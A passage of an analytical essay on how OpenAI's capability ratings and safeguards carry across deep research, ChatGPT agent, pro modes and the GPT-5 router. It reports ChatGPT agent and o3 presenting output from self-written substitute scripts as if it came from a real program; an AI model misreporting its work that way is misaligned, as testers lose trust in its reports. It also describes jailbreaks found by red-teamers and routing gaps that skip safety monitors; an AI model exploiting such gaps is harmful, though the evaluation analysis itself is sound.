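| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 68% | 68% |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | 11% | 11% |

OpenAI ran some tests only without browsing. One was the test of whether the model can reproduce OpenAI's own code changes, because OpenAI feared that its internal code would leak onto the internet. It also left the browser off in two persuasion games in which the model talks to GPT-4o, because the games don't require outside information.

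The browser barely changed these scores except in cybersecurity, where it seemed to help enormously. But OpenAI found that much of that gain came from contamination, meaning that the model found answers to the test online. The challenges came from public hacking competitions, and people had published solutions to many of them. The model found the hidden text itself in some attempts and crucial steps towards it in others.

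OpenAI therefore removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions. Since this left fewer than 12 attempts at some challenges, it compared the average success rate of a single attempt:

| Level of challenge | With browser, all attempts | With browser, contaminated attempts removed |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% |

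After this correction, the results with and without a browser differed by less than the margin of error. OpenAI concluded that browsing might not be meaningfully improving the model's hacking. That is fair, but removing attempts can bias the result in either direction. If the model mostly looked for hints when it was stuck, the filter removed attempts that would otherwise have failed, and the remaining success rate is too high. If it would have solved some of those challenges without hints, the filter discarded real successes.

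Copying the hidden text from a web page shows no skill at hacking. But attackers often use flaws that someone else has described in public, so finding a description and adapting it to a target is useful to them. OpenAI's filter removed both kinds of help, which makes it better suited to measuring how well the model solves a new problem than what someone could do with the product against an old, unpatched system.

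OpenAI avoided most of this difficulty in its rating by also looking at the uncorrected results. Even when it counted every contaminated success, the model fell short of the threshold for High. This supports a "not High" finding well, because contamination can only make the model look more capable. The scores without a browser already met the indicator for Medium, so the Medium rating seems to have come from the model and not from the browser.

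The same is true of model autonomy. OpenAI based the Medium rating mainly on SWE-bench Verified, where the model scored the same in both settings. It is less clear in biology, where browsing added 4 points on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge. The test's questions were unpublished, so the model must have found useful information rather than the answers. Experts who tried 31 scenarios for designing new threats also found deep research better than o1 at connecting scattered sources, though they rated none of the results High.

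For persuasion, by contrast, OpenAI's reasoning depended partly on the product. It noted that deep research is a poor choice for mass persuasion because it is slow, needs a lot of computing and has low usage limits. OpenAI could change all three without retraining the model, and this reasoning would not carry over to a faster version that needs less computing. The rating also rested on test results, in which the model's arguments scored below the level OpenAI would call clearly superhuman.

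### ChatGPT agent: a new model and new tools at once

ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, combines deep research's searching with Operator's visual browser. It also has a terminal and can connect to a user's other services, such as Google Drive. It launched with a new model from the same family as o3. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that, as a precaution, it would treat "this launch" as High in biology and chemistry.

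OpenAI wrote that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and that recent gains might each look minor but could together take a model over it. Considering the gains together avoids the mistake of comparing each model only with the one before it. OpenAI didn't cite any single test on which the agent had crossed the threshold.

The published biology results are indeed close to those of earlier models:

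| Test | Deep research | ChatGPT agent without refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating biological threats | Above 20% in every category, without safety training or a browser | Above 20% in every category, as was o3 with a browser |
| Virology troubleshooting | 62% with a browser, without safety training | No higher than earlier models |
| ProtocolQA | 28% with a browser, launched model | Highest of the models compared, but below the median expert's 42% |
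| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 72% with a browser | Between 63% and 80%, like the other models tested |

The rows show no sudden jump, though they are not exact comparisons, because the versions differ and OpenAI gives some of the agent's results only as charts. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the agent scored slightly lower than o3 when both could browse (91.4% against 95.4%). OpenAI explained that it used a browsing o3 for this comparison because the scores in the original o3 card came from a version without a browser. Using those scores would have credited the new model with a gain that came from the tool. OpenAI also found that some of the agent's apparent errors came from flaws in the test's answers.

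The clearest sign of a difference came from SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that later reviewed the gpt-oss study. Eight of its members tested a version of the agent without refusal training. They found it better than o3 on tasks that benefited from finding and analysing several sources, and roughly as good on tasks that didn't benefit much. On ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. An agent with o3's average 15% chance of answering each question correctly would get four or more right about 5% of the time. SecureBio had also chosen questions that o3 usually failed, which favours a new model, so this result alone doesn't prove much.

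The product apparently changed while SecureBio was running two of its other tests. The agent stopped searching, running code and reasoning at length, and answered after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores on the sampled questions fell below o3's. This also fits SecureBio's view that much of the agent's advantage came from long searches, although the agent lost thinking time as well as tools, and each test had only ten questions.

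Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with ChatGPT agent and judged it close to expert level at answering questions but weaker at operating software, perhaps because of technical glitches. In one of SecureBio's tests, it failed to install a biological design program, wrote its own substitute scripts and presented their output as if it came from the real program. o3 had made the same kind of false claim after similar failures.

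To separate the effect of the new model from that of the new tools, OpenAI would need to run o3 and the new model on the same questions, each with and without the agent's full set of tools. The published results cover only part of this comparison. The two models were about equally good at hacking without a browser, and they were close on most of the biology tests with one. OpenAI describes no biology test in which o3 had the agent's visual browser and terminal. Even the full comparison might not separate the two effects cleanly, because OpenAI trained the new model to work with tools, so the same tools may help it more than they help o3.

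The evidence suggests that the agent's model and tools together were better than o3 at research that requires many sources, and that the tools probably account for a good part of the improvement. Treating the launch as High therefore made more sense than arguing over whether the weights alone had crossed the threshold. But it raises a doubt about o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in April. If the tools supplied most of the gain, a developer who connected o3 to a similar browser and terminal might get much of it too, without the agent's safeguards.

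Those safeguards apply to the whole product. Automated monitors check users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers. OpenAI also tested whether the product, with its safeguards on, helped novices answer quizzes on producing two dangerous biological agents. Novices using ChatGPT agent averaged 50.5% on one quiz and 36.9% on the other, compared with 44.7% and 37.8% for those who had search engines but no language model. The study was designed to detect only a large effect, and it can't show how much ChatGPT agent would have helped without the safeguards.

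Some findings about safeguards did carry over between models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, began by attacking o3 behind an earlier set of protections. Over four rounds it found seven universal attacks (methods that work on many different requests). OpenAI could later reproduce them on early versions of the agent, and it fixed all seven. Successful attacks on one model are a good reason to suspect that a related model with similar protections is vulnerable too, though a related model that resists those seven may still have weaknesses of its own.

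In cybersecurity, OpenAI found the agent comparable to o3 and below High, but it tested less of the product than it had with deep research. It had made its set of hacking challenges harder since April, and it reran o3 and o4-mini on the new set for comparison. It focused on results without a browser so that the models couldn't look up solutions. That is the right setting for comparing the models' own skill, but the method used for deep research in February, which also counted contaminated successes, was better for deciding whether the product is below High.

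Contamination is also a weaker reason for leaving out the browser in the other hacking test, where the models attacked simulated networks that OpenAI had designed itself. One network imitated a small online shop running an open-source store package, and the intended attack used known web vulnerabilities. With hints, the models reliably found the login page and a password but couldn't find a way to run their own code on the server. A browser might have helped there, since people publish descriptions of known vulnerabilities.

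At launch, OpenAI limited the terminal's network access mostly to downloading images and certain datasets, which would have made the product poorly suited to attacks. But OpenAI said it might revisit that restriction, which is a safeguard, and version 2 rates capability separately from safeguards. Running the simulated networks with the browser on would have tested the "not High" finding more directly, with little risk that the model would find the answers online.

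## Pro modes: the same weights with more computation or another harness

Since December 2024 OpenAI has offered "pro" versions of its reasoning models, which cost more, take longer and usually give better answers. OpenAI has described several of them as the same model with more computation behind each answer. Any gain from such a mode has to come from how OpenAI runs the model, which makes it a simpler case than ChatGPT agent, where it was hard to tell whether a gain came from new training or new tools.

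### How extra attempts raise a score

A model can use extra computation to reason for longer or to make several attempts in parallel, from which some procedure picks one answer. OpenAI has published little about how its pro modes pick an answer.

If a model solves a task 10% of the time, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). The extra attempts only help if a person or program can recognise the correct answer. That is often easy in hacking, where an exploit can be tested by running it, but a novice in a laboratory may not be able to tell good advice from bad.

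Majority voting doesn't need a way to recognise the correct answer, but it fails when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose the correct answer comes up 10% of the time, one particular wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, and the remaining attempts all give different answers from one another. In ten attempts, the correct answer wins the vote only about 7% of the time, even if a random draw settles ties. That is worse than a single attempt, and with a hundred attempts the correct answer would almost never win.

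Real attempts also aren't independent draws at equally hard tasks. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, on expert-level hacking tasks and counted both how often one attempt succeeded and how often at least one of five did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has the results, and the last column adds what five attempts would give if they were independent and every task equally hard:

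| Model | One attempt | Five attempts | Five attempts, in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 71.4% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% | 90.5% | 99.6% |

The margins of error are 13 to 20 points, but both models fall short of the theoretical figure, presumably because they couldn't solve some tasks no matter how many times they tried. Even so, the older model with five attempts did about as well as the newer one with one attempt.

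Repeated attempts matter most when success is rare. Before its launch, ChatGPT agent failed all 16 trials of one simulated network attack. When OpenAI later ran 30 trials for the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the agent succeeded once. If its true success rate was 1 in 30, it would fail 16 trials in a row about 58% of the time, so the earlier failures were weak evidence of what someone with many attempts could do.

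A pro mode can also make a model more consistent. InfoQ (2025) reported that o3-pro beat o3 and o1-pro on OpenAI's "4/4 reliability" test, which counts a question as solved only if the model answers it correctly four times in a row. A model that is right 90% of the time would pass about 66% of these questions (0.9^4). Someone who can't check the answers, or who loses weeks of laboratory work on each wrong one, benefits more from consistency than from an occasional success.

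### From o1 pro to GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI's amended system card doesn't include o1 pro in its list of o1 versions, so any rating for o1 pro seems to have relied on tests of o1.

OpenAI was more explicit about o3-pro, released in June 2025. It wrote that readers could find the safety details in the o3 system card because o3-pro "uses the same underlying model as o3". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected that a system card is supposed to cover more than the model. He wrote that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should have said so. Zvi Mowshowitz wanted o3-pro included in the charts, since its scores had presumably changed.

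Sources differ on how much more capable o3-pro was than earlier models. Johnivan (2025) reported in *OpenAI Releases o3-pro, an Upgrade to Its 'Most Intelligent Model'* that it outperformed them on mathematics, science and coding benchmarks. *o3-pro*, a page in the research group Epoch AI's model database, ranks the model first of 121 on a general capability index at the time of its release. But the page also lists an OpenAI model from 16 April 2025, evidently o3, with the same rounded score of 147. That model was slightly ahead on two sets of abstract puzzles, while o3-pro led by 97% to 89% on a test of understanding long stories.

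So the best-ranked model on that index had no card of its own, but it was hardly better overall than a model that had one. OpenAI was probably right to apply o3's ratings to o3-pro for cybersecurity and self-improvement. Doing so is harder to defend for biology, where OpenAI had described its models in April as on the cusp of High and even a small gain could matter.

For GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI called the results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies" for gpt-5-thinking-pro, the same model with parallel computation, and did not rerun its general safety tests. It did run the biology tests on the pro version, because parallel computation can raise some scores and gpt-5-thinking was already near the High threshold in biology. OpenAI was right to compare the possible gain with the remaining margin. As a precaution, it treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology anyway.

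OpenAI found the GPT-5 models below High in cybersecurity, and its written results in that area don't mention the pro version. Without hints, the base model solved none of five simulated networks in 30 trials at each. More parallel attempts would probably not have changed much.

OpenAI seems to have published less about the next pro versions. Mahajan and a co-author criticized this in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), reporting that they found no published safety tests for GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, or GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026. The card that accompanied GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), is named after the ordinary version only.

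They had noticed the gap when they accidentally ran LAB-Bench, a set of questions on biological research, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, spending $6,000 on computing. They saw "quite a high uplift". Without tools, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 78.3% on questions about figures from scientific papers, comparable to Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. They guessed that GPT-5.2 Pro had been the best available model for some dual-use biology tasks for at least two months.

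This doesn't show that GPT-5.2 Pro was dangerous, since making a weapon takes much more than reading figures. Mahajan and the co-author thought GPT-5.4 Pro was highly unlikely to cause a catastrophe, mostly because of OpenAI's other safeguards. They corrected the post after readers pointed out that the practice went back at least to o3-pro and that pro versions were probably not separate models. They could not rule out that OpenAI had tested GPT-5.4 Pro internally without publishing the results.

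According to a commenter on the post, the likely argument for OpenAI's practice is that if the ordinary model is safe even when a malicious user builds a harness around it, it is also safe in OpenAI's own harness. An outsider can approximate a pro mode by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer. The imitation is imperfect because OpenAI hides the model's full reasoning from customers.

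The argument works if the testers used a harness at least as strong as the pro mode. If they tested only single answers, they haven't shown that the model is safe when someone makes ten attempts and keeps the best.

### The separate tests of GPT-5.5 Pro

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, it again called the base model's results strong proxies for the pro version. This time it stated a general rule: it would test GPT-5.5 Pro separately where the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks or appropriate safeguards posture". Zvi, in *GPT 5.5*, summarised this as testing Pro only where it matters. The separate biology results were these:

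| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI's level for comparison or concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | Below 80% | Below 80% | 81.67% | 80% (expert consensus) |
| General biochemistry | 30.97% | 32.32% | 39.26% | A gain of 30 points over GPT-5.4 |
| Picking out proteins that bind to a target | 3.46% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |
| Designing DNA sequences | 12.82% | 13.82% | 16.5% | 80% |

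On the tacit-knowledge test, the base model scored below the expert level of 80% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored above it, so applying the base model's result to GPT-5.5 Pro would have been wrong. GPT-5.5 Pro's lead over the experts is tiny, though, since its score of 81.67% would be 49 correct answers out of 60, and 48 would be exactly 80%. OpenAI scored this test both as usual and with refusals counted as correct, and didn't specify which method produced the figure for GPT-5.5 Pro.

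In general biochemistry, the pro setting added about 7 points, roughly five times as much as the step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The gain is well below the 30 points OpenAI had set in advance as its threshold for further investigation, but it suggests that a developer who compares each new model with the last and ignores the pro setting may miss the larger change.

The protein test shows that extra computation, such as a few more attempts, barely helps a model that has almost no chance of being right. The task was to find the one of five similar proteins that binds to a target. GPT-5.5 could hardly do it even with four attempts and access to a computer and browser, and the pro version didn't succeed at all.

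OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 Pro on one of its main cybersecurity tests, CVE-Bench, which requires a model to find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing their code. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro both did slightly better than earlier models. It skipped the capture-the-flag challenges for Pro because GPT-5.5 had already saturated them, meaning its scores were close to the maximum. That is a good reason not to spend money on the test, but a saturated test can't show how much stronger Pro is.

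OpenAI lists no Pro result for its 15 simulated networks either. GPT-5.5 broke into 14 of them. OpenAI counted a network as solved if any of 16 trials succeeded, so the base model's score already included much of the benefit of repeated attempts. An average success rate doesn't show this benefit. The security company Irregular found that GPT-5.5 solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 26%.

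### Which findings OpenAI carried up to GPT-5.5 Pro

OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology and cybersecurity, so those ratings would be too low for the pro version only if it had reached Critical.

OpenAI's cybersecurity evidence on that point carries over well to GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 look for exploitable flaws in widely used, well-defended software, in a harness that kept many lines of investigation going for days. Automatic checkers confirmed whether an exploit worked, so recognising a correct answer wasn't an obstacle. The test may well have used more parallel computation than GPT-5.5 Pro uses for a single request. The model found promising flaws but never produced a complete working attack. Extra attempts mostly add breadth of search, which OpenAI said wasn't the main problem. It attributed the failure mainly to poor judgment about which leads to pursue and how to develop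 them.

In AI self-improvement, by contrast, OpenAI found GPT-5.5 to be below High. The written results for this category don't mention GPT-5.5 Pro. If Pro does reach High, little would change in practice, because High in self-improvement requires only security controls that GPT-5.5 already needed for its other two High ratings. But readers would underestimate how much Pro could speed up AI research.

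One of the self-improvement tests shows why the base model's score may not settle the question. It has 20 problems from OpenAI's research, each of which took an OpenAI team more than a day to solve. The best of the three models compared, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 5.8% with one attempt per problem. If it had a 5.8% chance of solving each problem, ten attempts at a problem would include at least one success about 45% of the time. If it instead solved one problem almost every time and never solved the others, ten attempts would hardly raise the score. The average is consistent with either case, and so is GPT-5.5's lower score.

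On another test, which uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, GPT-5.5 reached a median score of 50.5% and was less reliable on problems that would have taken a person longer. A pro mode may partly fix this unreliability. GPT-5.5 Pro was probably still below High, but running it on these two tests would have been better evidence than the fact that it shares GPT-5.5's weights.

SecureBio, an outside tester, ran its biology tests on two pre-release checkpoints that differed slightly from the released GPT-5.5, and planned to rerun the tests. Applying its results to the pro version therefore means assuming that neither the last changes to the weights nor the extra computation made much difference.

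### The rule on the highest settings

In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it intends to test with "the highest-capability tier of system settings". OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Pro as a setting of GPT-5.5 when it reuses the base model's results. If that is right, Pro would seem to be the highest tier, and the rule would favour testing Pro and applying the result to the ordinary version. OpenAI mostly tested the ordinary version and applied the results to Pro.

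OpenAI could answer that the evaluations need only approximate an adversary's best effort, and that its own test harness can exceed the pro setting, as it probably did in the search for software flaws. Running every test in pro mode would also be expensive. The software developer Simon Willison noted that when o3-pro launched, it cost ten times as much per token (a short piece of text) as o3, though price isn't an exact measure of computation.

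A less demanding approach would be to test the pro version wherever OpenAI wants to conclude "not High" or "not Critical" and the test still has room to show a gain. If the pro version falls below the threshold, the ordinary version almost certainly does too. That inference isn't perfect, since o3-pro did slightly worse than o3 on some puzzles, but it is much safer than inferring that the pro version falls below the threshold because the ordinary version does.

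Even the highest setting on sale may not show everything a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its shorter hacking tasks and 100 million on its simulated networks. Performance was still improving at those limits.

A different harness can also change a score a great deal with the same weights, as the laboratory tasks in the o1 card showed. OpenAI commits to using the "best presently-available scaffolds", but these can include only harnesses that exist when it runs the tests. OpenAI says it monitors new techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed", but it doesn't specify how large an improvement would require new tests.

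## GPT-5: one product, several models and a router

GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, is a collection of models. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, a router sends it to one of them, and the person may not know which. A preparedness rating for GPT-5 could therefore describe one model or everything a user can do with all of them together, and those two ratings could differ.

### The models and the router

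In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI describes a fast model that answers most questions, a reasoning model for harder problems, and smaller versions of both that take over when a user reaches a usage limit. Developers can also call the reasoning models directly, including a very small one made for them. The last column shows which models OpenAI lists as having its safeguards for High biological capability:

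| Model | Use | Predecessor | Biology safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | Most questions in ChatGPT | GPT-4o | Not listed |
| gpt-5-main-mini | Replaces gpt-5-main at the usage limit | GPT-4o-mini | Not listed |
| gpt-5-thinking | Harder questions; developers | o3 | Yes |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Replaces gpt-5-thinking at the usage limit; developers | o4-mini | Yes |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | Developers | GPT-4.1-nano | Not listed |

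The safeguards also cover gpt-5-thinking-pro, the pro mode of gpt-5-thinking.

The router picks a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and explicit requests from the user, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training the router after launch on signals such as when users switch models by hand, which answers they prefer and whether answers are correct. The product can therefore get better or worse while every model in it stays the same. OpenAI said it planned to merge these capabilities into a single model in the near future.

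The 2026 paper *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* argues that OpenAI's public presentation of GPT-5 "deliberately makes the definition of model unclear". The paper's description of GPT-5 doesn't show that this was deliberate, and OpenAI labels each model separately in the system card. But OpenAI is inconsistent about what it rates. In biology, it treats "gpt-5-thinking" as High in the card's introduction and "this launch" as High in the results. In cybersecurity, it finds that the whole "gpt-5 model series" is below High. In AI self-improvement, it gives a finding only for gpt-5-thinking.

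### Which models had preparedness tests

OpenAI reports many of the scores only in charts. These are the main results that it gives in words, with a dash where it doesn't mention the smaller model:

| Test | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | No better than earlier models | About the same as gpt-5-thinking |
| Simulated networks without hints | 0 of 5 solved | 1 of 5 solved, in 2 of 30 trials |
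| Simulated networks with hints | 2 of 5 solved, infrequently | 4 of 5 solved, one of them consistently |
| Pattern Labs: avoiding detection | 51% | – |
| Pattern Labs: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 35% | – |
| Pattern Labs: simulated network attacks | 49% | – |
| SecureBio's virology test | 41.4% | – |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | Between 63% and 80% | – |
| ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory procedures) | Below 42% | – |
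| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished procedures) | One point above o3 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | Among the two highest scores | Among the two highest scores |
| Problems from OpenAI's own research | 2% | – |
| Length of task completed half the time (METR) | About 2 h 15 min | – |

The written preparedness results don't mention gpt-5-main, gpt-5-main-mini or gpt-5-thinking-nano. An appendix has results for the three smaller models, but only on standard safeguard tests, such as those for responses to forbidden requests, jailbreaks and harmful images.

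OpenAI lists o3, ChatGPT agent, gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini as the models it ran on the simulated networks. Its cybersecurity finding for the rest of the GPT-5 series is therefore at least partly an inference from the two larger GPT-5 reasoning models.

OpenAI ran all the preparedness tests at the longest answer length the models had learned to produce. This was above the highest setting that developers could choose, so the tested models had an advantage over the product in that respect. But results from the versions without refusal training can understate the released model's ability, because those versions scored lower on some tests. SecureBio found that gpt-5-thinking answered 53.7% of its questions about human pathogens correctly, while the version without refusals answered 42.9%. o3 showed a similar gap, 58.3% to 46.0%. Refusals were rare or absent on these tests, so removing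 them could add little, and the extra training may have reduced the models' ability.

### What the High rating in biology covers

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated the model as High as a precaution, as it had with ChatGPT agent, mainly to be ready for future, possibly more capable updates. SecureBio found gpt-5-thinking broadly similar to o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in April. The rating is thus partly about models that didn't exist yet, and OpenAI can apply it to an improved version of gpt-5-thinking without showing that the improvement is small, as long as the new version isn't near Critical.

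OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking-mini the same protections without publishing a separate biological finding for it. The smaller model did much worse on SimpleQA's factual questions, but treating it as possibly High is sensible because OpenAI already had the safeguards and the smaller model automatically takes over from the larger one.

It is less obvious why gpt-5-main should be exempt. It answered more than twice as many SimpleQA questions correctly as gpt-5-thinking-mini. On the hardest part of HealthBench, which consists of health conversations, the order was different:

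| Model | SimpleQA, no web access | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 46.2% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 25.5% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 40.3% |

So gpt-5-main seems to have more factual knowledge than gpt-5-thinking-mini but to apply it less well in difficult cases. It scored lower than gpt-5-thinking on both tests. OpenAI considered gpt-5-thinking only on the cusp of High, so gpt-5-main was probably below the threshold. This argument is decent, but a biology test of gpt-5-main would have been better evidence than general knowledge and health questions.

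The smallest model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, got 11% on SimpleQA. In biology, this makes a High capability unlikely.

### When the best model's rating doesn't cover the product

The rating of a product's strongest model may understate what the product can do. Even if gpt-5-thinking is below High in some category and every other model is weaker, the product could be High, because "weaker" usually means weaker on average, and a router can send each task to whichever model is best at it.

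Here is an invented example. A test has two types of task in equal numbers, and the indicative threshold is 60%:

| | Type A | Type B | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Second model | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Both models with a perfect router | 80% | 60% | 70% |

Neither model reaches the threshold, but the product scores 10 points above it. If a developer tested the models separately and gave the product the higher of the two scores, that score would be 20 points too low.

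In general, let p<sub>i</sub>(t) be the success rate of model i on task type t, and w(t) the share of the test made up of that type. Then:

- model i alone scores the sum of w(t) × p<sub>i</sub>(t) over all types;
- a perfect router scores the sum of w(t) × max<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub>(t), using the best model for each type.

The router's score can't be lower than any single model's. It equals the best model's score only if that model is at least as good as the others on every type of task in the test. If the first model in the example had also scored 60% on type B, it would have scored 70% alone, and adding the second model would not have raised the score.

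Real routers sometimes choose the worse model. If this one chooses the better model with probability q on both types of task, the product scores 25 + 45q percent. The product scores higher than the first model when q is above about 56% and reaches the threshold when q is about 78%. Training the router can therefore take the product over the threshold without any change to the models.

The effect can be larger when one job needs several skills. Suppose an attack requires success at a type A task and then a type B task, and the two steps are independent. The first model completes both 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2) and the second 18% (0.3 × 0.6). Using the first model for the first step and the second for the second step raises this to 48% (0.8 × 0.6). Research has found that people can sometimes combine individually safe models to do harmful tasks that none of the models would complete alone.

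### How the example applies to GPT-5

On the simulated networks, gpt-5-thinking-mini did noticeably better than the larger gpt-5-thinking, and with hints it was the first model to break into the imitation online shop. OpenAI thinks this is probably because gpt-5-thinking typically stopped sooner. If so, the larger model may have had abilities that the test didn't bring out, and a harness that made it keep going might have closed the gap.

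Without hints, the difference is small enough to be due to chance. gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one network in 2 of 30 trials and gpt-5-thinking never did. If both models were equally likely to succeed and there were two successes in 60 trials, both successes would come from gpt-5-thinking-mini about 25% of the time. The results with hints are more convincing because gpt-5-thinking-mini solved that network consistently and three others at least occasionally.

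OpenAI would have missed this if it had tested only gpt-5-thinking and assumed that the smaller model was weaker. It tested both, and between them they solved only one network without hints, an easy one. In Pattern Labs' evaluation, gpt-5-thinking solved none of the four hard challenges. The finding that GPT-5 was below High in cybersecurity therefore looks right, and it would have been the same even if a router had always picked the better of these two models for each network.

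OpenAI doesn't report any test in which the models took turns within one attack. A network attack needs planning, searching and exploitation, so it resembles the two-step job in the example more than a set of separate questions. Given how rarely either model succeeded alone, switching between them might not have helped much, but the published results can't show whether it would have. They provide even less information about gpt-5-thinking-nano. Its low factual score is weak evidence about its hacking ability, particularly since a smaller reasoning model outperformed a larger one.

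A developer could get a better estimate for the product from tests it has already run. It would take the highest score any model got on each challenge and average those scores. The result is the score of a perfect router that sends each whole challenge to one model. With few trials, this estimate is slightly too high because the best results are partly luck, but that error is tolerable when the aim is to show that the product is below a threshold.

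### Attackers who don't need the router

OpenAI's router matters a lot to someone who leaves the settings alone, but much less to a determined attacker. From the start, developers could call the reasoning models directly, and ChatGPT users could ask for more thinking. Soon after launch, OpenAI added a choice between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected most users to want Auto.

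An attacker who can check the answers may do better than a perfect router. In the example, they could give every task to both models and keep whichever answer works. If the models' failures are independent, at least one model succeeds on 86% of type A tasks and 68% of type B, or 77% overall. For a capability rating, the developer should therefore assume that the user can pick the right model, because testing only through the router could make a product look safer if the router chooses models poorly.

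OpenAI attached its biological monitors to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, so they protect only requests that reach those models. If the router sends a question about pathogens to gpt-5-main, the monitors may never check it. All the GPT-5 models have safety training, and the lack of monitors matters little if gpt-5-main can't give dangerous help. But exempting gpt-5-main from monitoring then depends entirely on it being below the High capability threshold, and OpenAI did not state a biology result for it in words.

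OpenAI also relied on earlier evidence for GPT-5's safeguards, reusing the monitors from ChatGPT agent without testing them again. In the earlier tests, the first monitor identified 96% of conversations about biology, and the second detected about 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult set. Because the monitors process text, most of this performance should carry over to GPT-5. However, GPT-5's safety training was new and trained the models to give a safe partial answer where earlier models might have refused, which could produce more borderline text for the monitors to classify.

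Outside attacks on gpt-5-thinking partly filled this gap. OpenAI sampled 60 apparently successful attacks from a contest run by the company Gray Swan and found that its output monitor would have blocked 58, while the other two were grading errors. The UK AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was patching it. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, OpenAI published results of its safety training on difficult biological prompts. The model gave safe responses 93.6% of the time, compared with 92.1% for gpt-5-thinking.

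### How the router changed after launch

Altman said that the router, or "autoswitcher", was out of commission for part of its first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (Axios, *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). In an update reproduced by Willison (2025), he also promised to adjust when the router switches models and to show more clearly which model was answering. The fault presumably left hard questions with the fast model. This would have made the product less capable on the default setting, and those questions would also have bypassed any safeguards attached only to the reasoning models.

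In September, OpenAI started using the router as a safeguard. The company said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as ones showing acute distress, to a reasoning model whichever model the user had chosen, because reasoning models followed its safety guidelines more consistently. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said later that month that the switch was temporary and happened message by message, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

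The Decoder reported that users also identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety" that seemed to receive some of these messages. OpenAI's system card doesn't list a model by that name. The variant may have been gpt-5-main with different instructions or a separately trained model, and only the second would have new weights to rate.

OpenAI changed the routing again on 3 October 2025, when it updated the fast model, by then called GPT-5 Instant in ChatGPT. The router had been sending conversations that showed signs of distress to a reasoning model because the fast model handled them less well. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the updated model handled them as well as the reasoning model did, so the router would now send them to GPT-5 Instant instead.

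This is the one change for which OpenAI published new tests, in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It compared the new version with one from 15 August:

| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses on mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Safe responses on emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Correct answers on SimpleQA | 46% | 44% |

OpenAI had built the first two tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August scores don't measure how the model performs in ordinary conversations. The addendum also includes tests of forbidden content, jailbreaks and images, but no preparedness tests. Training a model to respond better to people in distress is unlikely to teach it virology or hacking, and the small drop on SimpleQA is consistent with that. The decision not to repeat the capability tests therefore seems reasonable for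 this update.

OpenAI describes the baseline, the 15 August version, as a model with its own launch, so the default model had apparently already changed about a week after GPT-5 came out. By October, anyone applying the system card's cybersecurity finding to the default model had to assume that it extended from the tested reasoning models to gpt-5-main and still held after two updates.

METR was clearer about which later models its findings might cover. It judged that gpt-5-thinking was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, seriously mislead them about its abilities, or copy itself and operate independently. It added that these conclusions would probably still hold after a further improvement no larger than the one from o3 to gpt-5-thinking. METR measured that improvement as an increase of about 45 minutes in the length of task the model could complete half the time. A developer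 could use such a margin to decide when an update needs a new assessment, but this one covers only the reasoning model and METR's three risks.

### From automatic routing to a setting

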